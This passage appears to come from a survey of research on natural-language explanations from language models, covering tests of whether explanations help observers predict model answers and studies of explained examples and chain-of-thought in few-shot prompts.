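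Hase and colleagues call it leakage when an explanation gives the answer away. To detect this, they give the observer the explanation without the question and check whether it still predicts the answer. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Good reasons often point to the answer, so throwing out every leaking explanation would leave very few. The researchers instead calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two groups equal weight:

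$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

In a made-up set of 100 explanations, 90 leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other 10 lower it from 70% to 60%. The ordinary gain across all 100 is 17 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5.

Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On CoS-E, the observer predicted 92.3% of a joint model's answers when given the explanations the model wrote after answering, and 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people. Crowdworkers' ratings did little to reveal the problem, because leakage predicted the ratings better than the observer's overall accuracy did.

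Asking about a related question removes the simplest kind of leakage, because the observer already knows the first answer in both rounds. But an explanation can still contain facts that answer the second question, regardless of which model is answering.

### Attributions and written reasons in one test

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared both kinds of explanation on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. Hong and Roth built 1,204 pairs, each an original question and a randomly chosen follow-up about the same passage. Three small open models from 2024 answered both questions in each pair. The observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to the follow-up, or "NA" if it expected the model to find no answer.

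MExGen, the attribution method for generated text, produced the highlights by scoring the passage's sentences and then the words in the top-scoring sentence. Hong and Roth used fixed templates to turn the results into sentences. For a question about who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the word template produced 'The most important token for the model's prediction is "Arthur"'. The sentence template quoted the whole top-scoring sentence, and a hybrid template gave both. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. For the free-form explanations, each model either justified its answer afterward or reasoned step by step before answering.

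The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
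| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

In the engine example, the top word was useless because the observer already knew that the model's answer was "Arthur Woolf". The poor result for fluent rewrites is more surprising, because they used the same evidence as the quoted sentences. The rewrite about the engine kept Woolf, the patent and the date, but dropped the first half of the sentence, about an 1804 method for reducing heating and cooling. That half could have helped with a follow-up question about the method. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

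In Hong and Roth's formal description of the test, the observer sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence helps partly because it shows the observer some of the text that the model read.

One of their examples suggests that this happened. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted 1890. According to the chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. With this explanation, the observer correctly predicted "NA". An observer that had read the passage probably would not have predicted 1890.

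The choice of sentence still mattered. For Llama, the sentence that MExGen ranked first added 16.9 points, while a randomly chosen one added 4.5. The gain from attributed sentences also depended heavily on which model made the predictions. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the top sentence added only 3.9 points, while chains of thought still added 17.9.

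### How much of the gain describes the model

If chains of thought helped by describing how a particular model works, one model's reasoning should be much less useful for predicting another model's answers. Hong and Roth tested this by swapping chains of thought between models. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's answers, and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers.

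That comparison changes both the model being predicted and whether the reasoning came from that model. Mistral seems harder to predict anyway, because even its own reasoning added only 18.4 points. It is fairer to compare different models' reasoning for the same target model, as in each row of this table.

| Model to predict | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
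|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

A model's own reasoning was always the most useful, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. On average, it added 21.5 points, while another model's reasoning added 19.6. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the task, as Hong and Roth accept. Some of the shared reasoning may also describe the models correctly, since several models can reach an answer in the same way, but this test can't separate that from information about the passage and the task.

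Hong and Roth also ran a teacher–student test. They trained a smaller Qwen model, the student, to imitate one of the three models, the teacher. One student was trained on the teacher's answers alone and another on its answers and explanations. Both students then answered follow-up questions given the passage but no explanation, and Hong and Roth counted how often each student's answers matched the teacher's.

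Training on quoted sentences changed the agreement by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, although the same explanations had helped GPT-5-mini considerably. One likely reason is that the students also read the passage, so a sentence quoted from it gave them little new information. Chains of thought raised the agreement by 15.3 points with Llama as the teacher but by only 3.3 with Mistral. With Mistral, explanations written after the answer raised it slightly more, by 4.3 points.

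Hong and Roth argue that leakage can't easily account for the gains from chains of thought, since the students had no explanation to copy. That seems right, but step-by-step reasoning may also have taught the students to read more carefully, and better readers would agree more often with any competent teacher. The Llama result is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning described Llama in particular.

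### Small changes to realistic cases

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the observer sees the full question in both rounds, so an explanation can't help by revealing part of the input. Each question has two possible answers. Most questions describe a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may soon leave, but one of the seven datasets contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The study uses 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 pairs in all.

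For the six datasets about people, the related question describes another real record that differs in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Five models acted as observers and predicted the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations usually came with a list of the "most important factors", so observers often had something close to a highlight alongside the free-form text. The results don't show how much each part helped.

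A gain of a few points means more when there is little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation made the predictions worse.

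Here are the results for six of the models, averaged over the five observers, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

All 18 models had positive normalized gains, from 11% to 37%. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, so stronger models don't generally produce better self-explanations.

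The averages combine topics with very different results. The normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from some models made predictions worse. The gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30% on these dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations written for users gave higher gains than raw chains of thought from the Qwen 3 models. This conflicts less with the SQuAD results than it seems to, because the Qwen 3 chains averaged 722 words, while those in Hong and Roth's study averaged just over 30 and were themselves written to cite evidence from the passage.

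### A model's own explanations and other models' explanations

Explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model had kept its answer, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any confident justification of the first answer might have had this effect, even one written by a different model.

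Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The largest drop was for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%. Explanations from other models thus preserved 88% to 95% of the gain, similar to the nine-tenths in the SQuAD test.

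An example illustrates the remaining advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job soon. GPT-5.2's main reason was her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized low pay and an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the related question, the employee had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when they had that model's explanation and incorrectly when they had the other's.

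Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. They note that it also appears for the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to draw on. But a model might write that tenure matters and then rely on tenure in the next case simply because the same weights produce both outputs. It would not need to detect what led to its first answer. This distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer had a hidden cause, but not to a user who only wants to predict the model.

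### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Their definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some cases that were hard to predict anyway.

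One such case is a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 justified its first choice in a similar way and made the same switch.

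A reader of either explanation would have concluded that gender played no part. The models answered each scenario only once, so chance could have contributed to this switch. But randomness explains only a minority of the failures overall. Mayne and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B answer the questions repeatedly and calculated that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 78%. The observers reached 36% with the model's explanations.

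For predictions of income, changes to education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, but changes to race, sex or age did not. The wider data therefore don't support the idea, which the dilemma might suggest, that models' explanations mainly leave out socially sensitive reasons. The explanations seem to be less accurate about how ordinary evidence affects a prediction.

### Models in place of human observers

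Both studies used models as observers, and the size of the gain depends on the observer. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations helped less when the observer already predicted well. They added about 5 points for the two strongest observers and 11 to 12 for the other three. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of about 24% for the stronger observers and 33% to 36% for the weaker ones.

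A model observer may also make little use of explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave observers examples of a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its answers to new texts. The explanations included both attributions and free-form text. They improved the predictions only slightly, and most predictions stayed the same whichever prompt the observers received. Observers often seemed to classify the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. On IMDB film reviews, their predictions matched the correct label almost every time, although the classifier was wrong on half of the test items.

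Hiding the class names prevents observers from simply predicting the correct answer, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. When Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", a deliberately empty explanation, which revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon", beat every real method in its category. This is Hase and colleagues' leakage problem. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors. Their observers were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently. To discourage observers from predicting the correct answer, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns them that the model makes mistakes, so this strategy will not work.

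The gains may also be specific to questions with a few fixed features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models gave no benefit to five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves led them to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior. These claims helped the weak observers, but many were wrong, which made the strong observers less accurate.

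The most direct comparison with people comes from an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that required background knowledge. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 14 predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

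Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but they could mislead by being persuasive. One volunteer abandoned a correct prediction because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which seemed to imply that it would call police work dangerous.

Model observers in the same study gained 15 to 32 points on average, and explanations written after the answer helped them about as much as chains of thought did. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the model observer's prediction matched a person's only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. There were few volunteers, and GPT-4 is an old model, but the large gains that model observers show in the SQuAD and patient-profile tests are still poor evidence that people would benefit as much. Neither of those two studies tested human observers, so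 they also don't show whether people would learn more from a quoted sentence or from a written reason.

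## Free-form explanations in few-shot prompts

Someone who adds explanations to a few-shot prompt has to decide whether to put them before or after the answers. The e-SNLI prompt shown earlier had them after the answers. Here is a shorter version with the explanation first:

```
Premise: An adult holds a stick.
Hypothesis: The adult is empty-handed.
Explanation: Someone with a stick in hand is not empty-handed.
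Answer: contradiction

Premise: A woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler.
Hypothesis: The toddler is near his grandmother.
Explanation:
```

The model continues by writing a reason for the grandmother pair and then a label. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call this format explain-then-predict, and the one with the answer first predict-then-explain. Let $x$ be the new item, $e$ its explanation, $y$ its answer and $D$ the set of solved examples, including their explanations. In explain-then-predict, the model generates

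$$e \sim p(e \mid x, D), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, e, D)$$

and in predict-then-explain it generates

$$y \sim p(y \mid x, D), \qquad e \sim p(e \mid x, y, D)$$

When the explanation comes first, a bad explanation can lead to a wrong answer. If the model writes that a woman who follows a toddler must be his grandmother, it will probably then write "entailment". In predict-then-explain, the model writes its explanation after $y$, so only the explanations in $D$ can affect $y$. The sentence about the stick might do so by showing how strictly to read a hypothesis. Predict-then-explain also takes less compute when the user needs only the label, because the model can stop after one word.

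### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that explain-then-predict could improve reasoning. For most of their math tests, they wrote eight solved examples by hand, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer, and compared this prompt with one that gave only questions and answers. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 without reasoning in the examples, but when the examples included it, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

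The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Answers only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM model slightly beat the previous best result of 55%, which came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model that checked its answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, though it tripled PaLM 62B's score. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower with the method than without it.

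The gains also depended on the task. On single-step math problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with either prompt. On CommonsenseQA, reasoning lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5% and raised PaLM's only from 78.1% to 79.9%. The largest gains came on artificial tasks with a fixed procedure. For example, LaMDA's accuracy at joining the last letters of two names rose from 5.8% to 77.5%.

The method was fairly robust to differences in who wrote the reasoning and in what style. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored between 11% and 18% with reasoning written by three of the researchers or by crowdworkers, compared with 6.5% without reasoning. The writer mattered more on some other tasks. When the model had to track whether a coin was heads up, it scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the researchers couldn't write reasoning that taught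 a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a version that worked perfectly.

### Separating order, length and content

Adding reasoning makes the prompt longer and makes the model write more before it answers. To find out which change mattered, Wei and colleagues tested two more prompts. One put the reasoning after the answer. The other made the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K, on an easier set of math problems (MAWPS), on judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, and on joining letters.

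| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Sports | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 59.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 85.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 61.6 | 7.2 |

Putting the reasoning after the answer keeps the length and content of the examples the same but removes almost all the benefit. So on these tasks, the model did better because it wrote out its own steps before answering. The result for dots also supports this, but it is a weaker control because the number of dots matched the length of the equation needed for the problem, which is shorter than a full chain of reasoning.

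Until then, researchers had usually put explanations after the answer. Wei and colleagues give several examples, including a 2022 paper by Lampinen and colleagues on whether language models can learn from explanations in context. Explanations placed after the answer can still help on tasks that need few intermediate steps. In *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT corrected grammatical errors better when the solved examples included explanations, and placing these before or after the corrected sentence made little difference. The explanations may have helped by showing the models which kinds of error to correct. Ye and Durrett found mostly small to moderate gains on textual reasoning with the models of the time.

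### Steps and wording

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, treated an explanation as a series of computation steps joined by ordinary wording, and damaged each part separately. In one GSM8K problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The full explanation works out in short sentences that 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. In the damaged versions, the researchers

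- left out the 74,
- left out both calculations,
- changed the results to 62 and 27, or
- kept the equations and removed the sentences around them.

They also tried replacing the whole explanation with one from another problem. These replacements resemble the originals in length and style, so the swap tests whether the content matters.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each of four models solved. OPT and the original GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and OpenAI had trained the other two to follow instructions.

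| Explanations in the examples | OPT 175B | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Complete | 32.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| First result missing | 19.0 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| Both calculations missing | 10.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
| Wrong numbers | 18.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Equations only | 8.0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| From another problem | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 34.5 |

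Removing the wording from the explanations lowered every model's score by at least 6 points, and removing the calculations lowered it by at least 10. For three of the four models, using explanations from other problems gave worse results than using none, so added text alone doesn't help them. The fourth model, text-davinci-002, gained 8 points from these mismatched explanations and 31 from the matching ones, so part of its gain probably came from a general cue to write out steps.

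Partly correct explanations don't help every model, although Ye and colleagues say that models still benefit from them. When the explanations contained wrong numbers, text-davinci-002 scored 10 points lower than with no explanations. The altered examples also ended in the wrong answer (27 instead of 39 in the problem about chocolates), so the faulty steps may not be the only cause of the drop.

On easier tasks, the same model, text-davinci-002, hardly needed correct steps. It joined the last letters of two words correctly 99.5% of the time even after examples with false statements, such as that the last letter of "Bill" is "y". These statements still show that the task is to find the last letter of each word, which the model could do without a correct demonstration.

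### Choosing examples that complement each other

Examples in a prompt can also supply information that other examples lack. GPT-3 joined letters correctly 16.0% of the time when every explanation left out the individual letters, and 49.5% of the time when every explanation left out the joined result. With half of each kind in the prompt, it reached 56.5%, close to the 59.0% for complete explanations. The effect was much smaller on math problems that needed both addition and multiplication, where text-davinci-002 solved about 50% after examples of only one operation and 52% after a mixture.

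This suggested a way to choose examples. A common method is to pick the solved questions most similar to the new one, but these may all demonstrate the same kind of reasoning. Ye and colleagues used maximal marginal relevance, a rule from document search that also rewards variety. It picks one example at a time, always taking the candidate $q_j$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, S(q, q_j) - (1-\lambda) \max_{q_i \in T} S(q_j, q_i)$$

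Here $q$ is the new question, $T$ is the set of examples already picked, and $S$ measures how similar two questions are. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the new question and 0.8 to an example already picked scores 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. A second candidate, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, so the rule picks it despite its lower relevance.

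The researchers chose eight examples from a pool of 512 for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on text and code. The table gives the model's accuracy when they measured similarity with BERTScore.

| Examples | GSM8K | ECQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Most similar | 66.7 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Similar but varied | 68.2 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

Values of $\lambda$ around 0.5 or 0.6 worked best. With $\lambda$ at 0, the rule doesn't use the new question, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 63.5%. For e-SNLI, the similarity measure mattered more than variety. Picking the examples after which the model assigned the new question the highest probability gave 81.6%, and adding variety left this almost unchanged at 81.5%. The rule also compares only the questions, and varied questions don't always come with varied reasoning.

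### When the model already reasons without examples

The models in these experiments rarely wrote out their reasoning unless the prompt led them to, but later models learn to do so during training. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether explained examples still improve math performance on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

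The examples seemed to help on GSM8K only because of a scoring error. Common evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the answer and often misread the boxed answers that models gave without examples. The examples made models end with a phrase such as "So the answer is 9", which the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompt without examples did best.

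With correct scoring, explained examples clearly helped only the weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, the original Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They didn't help Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B or, in most cases, the larger Qwen2.5 models. Newer training seems to provide what the examples used to, since size alone doesn't explain why they helped Llama 2 7B but not the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Explanations written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the standard ones, but they rarely beat a prompt without examples. When the researchers replaced half the words in the explanations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters hardly fell in most settings.

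Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, citing maps that show low attention to that part of the prompt. Attention weights are weak evidence, for the reasons Jain and Wallace gave, and the paper's own error counts suggest that the examples do have an effect. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong in both cases. The model always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The examples evidently changed many answers, introducing about as many errors as they fixed.

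Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, also used GSM8K and models from 2024, but they included prompts that gave only the problem. They compared solutions from the dataset with solutions each model wrote itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the rows with examples show the best result with 1 to 16 examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
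|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples with the dataset's solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Examples with the model's own solutions | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The dataset's solutions lowered the accuracy of Mathstral, a model specialized in math, by almost 10 points. They raised Llama's by 13, but a five-word instruction raised it slightly more. Pushkin and colleagues argue that such examples guide a model toward reasoning but also distract it, because it has to adopt an unfamiliar style and format. The results for the models' own solutions fit this account. These examples did not lower accuracy compared with giving only the problem, and with 16 of them Llama scored 3 points higher than with the instruction.

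Answer format can easily distort such comparisons. With one example from the dataset, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a number.

### Closely matched examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer solutions than those in GSM8K, so ordinary worked examples might be too crude for them. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help*, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches and put one or more in the prompt. The test problems came from AIME 2025, a math competition for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five models had up to 32 billion parameters, and two of them had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's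 solutions, so the examples were similar in style to their training data.

Every model did worse with examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. Accuracy on GPQA fell less, by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

Wang and colleagues analyze these failures with the same formula as for explain-then-predict, where $z$ is now the model's long reasoning:

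$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D)$$

The examples $D$ appear in both factors, so they can mislead the model both while it reasons and when it gives its final answer. The researchers propose two causes. The model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy steps from its solution, or it may fail to pick out and adapt the useful strategy in an example.

A problem about a row of 16 chairs illustrates the failure to adapt a strategy. The task is to choose chairs so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The example in the prompt ruled out certain neighboring pairs by listing them all. The model wrongly assumed that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent. It could have listed the neighboring chairs as the example did and then ruled out triples.

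The paper's illustration of copying is less convincing. The example in the prompt splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test problem is about eight-digit numbers that use each of these digits once and are divisible by 22. In the model's solution, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both add up to 18. Wang and colleagues count this as a misapplied shortcut, but the step is correct, even if the model may have copied it instead of deriving it. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even. Divisibility by 11 then requires a difference of 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require four of the digits to add up to 7, but any four add up to at least 10.

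A simple repair is to let the model reason with the examples in the prompt, then remove them before it answers. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one example, but not as well as a prompt with none. A fuller repair, called Insight-to-Solve, also keeps the example's solution away from the reasoning about the new problem. It works in three steps:

1. The model compares the two questions and notes how they differ.
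2. From this comparison and the example's solution, it writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem using only those notes.

With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34% without examples to 48%, a gain of about four of the 30 problems. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. The reasoning models gained less: o1-mini gained 2.7 points, and three open models gained 4 to 6.

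These gains could come partly from the extra computation. When the open models instead solved each problem three times without examples and took the most common answer, they scored only 1 to 3 points lower than with Insight-to-Solve. The largest of the three scored 54.0% with Insight-to-Solve, but 56.7% when it repeatedly revised its own answer and 58.0% when it used its earlier answers as hints, and neither of these methods uses solved examples. With three added rounds of revision, Insight-to-Solve reached 60.0%. The method clearly prevents the harm from examples, but the evidence that the examples then help is weaker.

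### Rules that the model has to infer

A math problem states what the model has to work out, but in other tasks the model has to infer the rule from the solved examples alone. The ARC puzzles, for example, show grids of symbols before and after some change, and the model has to apply the same change to a new grid. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine such datasets. Their examples contained no explanations, and the researchers varied only whether the model reasoned before answering.

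Reasoning lowered average accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The loss was relatively larger for symbols than for text, and it grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where that number was varied.

Zheng and colleagues found two likely reasons. One is that reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer, which seems to make the examples less useful. To separate this effect from the content of the reasoning, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. But on two datasets, models did better after reciting than after reasoning, so the extra distance can't be the only problem.

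The other reason is that the models were bad at stating the rule. MiniSCAN is a task with a small invented language. When researchers tested inferring the rule and applying it separately, the models did both correctly for only 5.3% of items, but they answered 16.7% correctly when they wrote out their reasoning first. Many correct answers must therefore have followed a wrong statement of the rule, so the written reasoning in those cases can't be a faithful account of how the model found the answer.

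Long reasoning didn't solve the problem for the reasoning models of early 2025. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, averaged 26.5% by answering directly with about a thirteenth as many tokens. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, did worse than all four ordinary models in the comparison. Because the solved examples had no explanations, the study doesn't show whether stating the rule in each one would have helped. It might have, since the models had the most trouble inferring the rule.

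### Tests on newer models

Explained examples still help some models released in 2026. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng et al., 2026) tested open models on ProverQA, a set of logic problems, with either no examples or eight that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent for four 2026 models and, for comparison, one from 2024.

| Model | Medium, no examples | Medium, eight | Hard, no examples | Hard, eight |
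|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.3 | 87.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

The examples helped the newer models in six of eight comparisons, and they helped the small Gemma model most. The two losses, both on hard problems, were under 2 points. These results are more favorable than those for Qwen2.5 on math. However, the study did not test the same examples without their reasoning, so the gains may come from the examples rather than the explanations.

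Qiu and colleagues also found that correct examples can lower accuracy. They added irrelevant facts to the example problems and shuffled the premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. When they did this to all eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hard problems fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without examples. Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

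Explanations may be more useful when a task depends on standards that the question doesn't spell out. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), models judged how well articles reported clinical trials, and adding explanations to the examples improved their performance. With one example, a human explanation worked better than a generated one. Five examples with generated explanations worked best, so the larger number made up for their lower quality.

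Base models, which have learned only to continue text, still depend on worked examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer solutions in the examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For harder problems, its developers left the examples out because they can limit how long a model reasons. Without examples, some base models, such as Qwen3.5-35B, could still solve difficult tasks, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse.

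More capable models can also learn a lot from examples without explanations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models on tracking positions in a graph whose points were named after fruits. The models had to answer with one word and no explanation, with their hidden reasoning set to low or none. GPT-6.1-Terra still exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 solved examples. The study didn't test examples with explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have raised accuracy further or reduced the number of examples needed.

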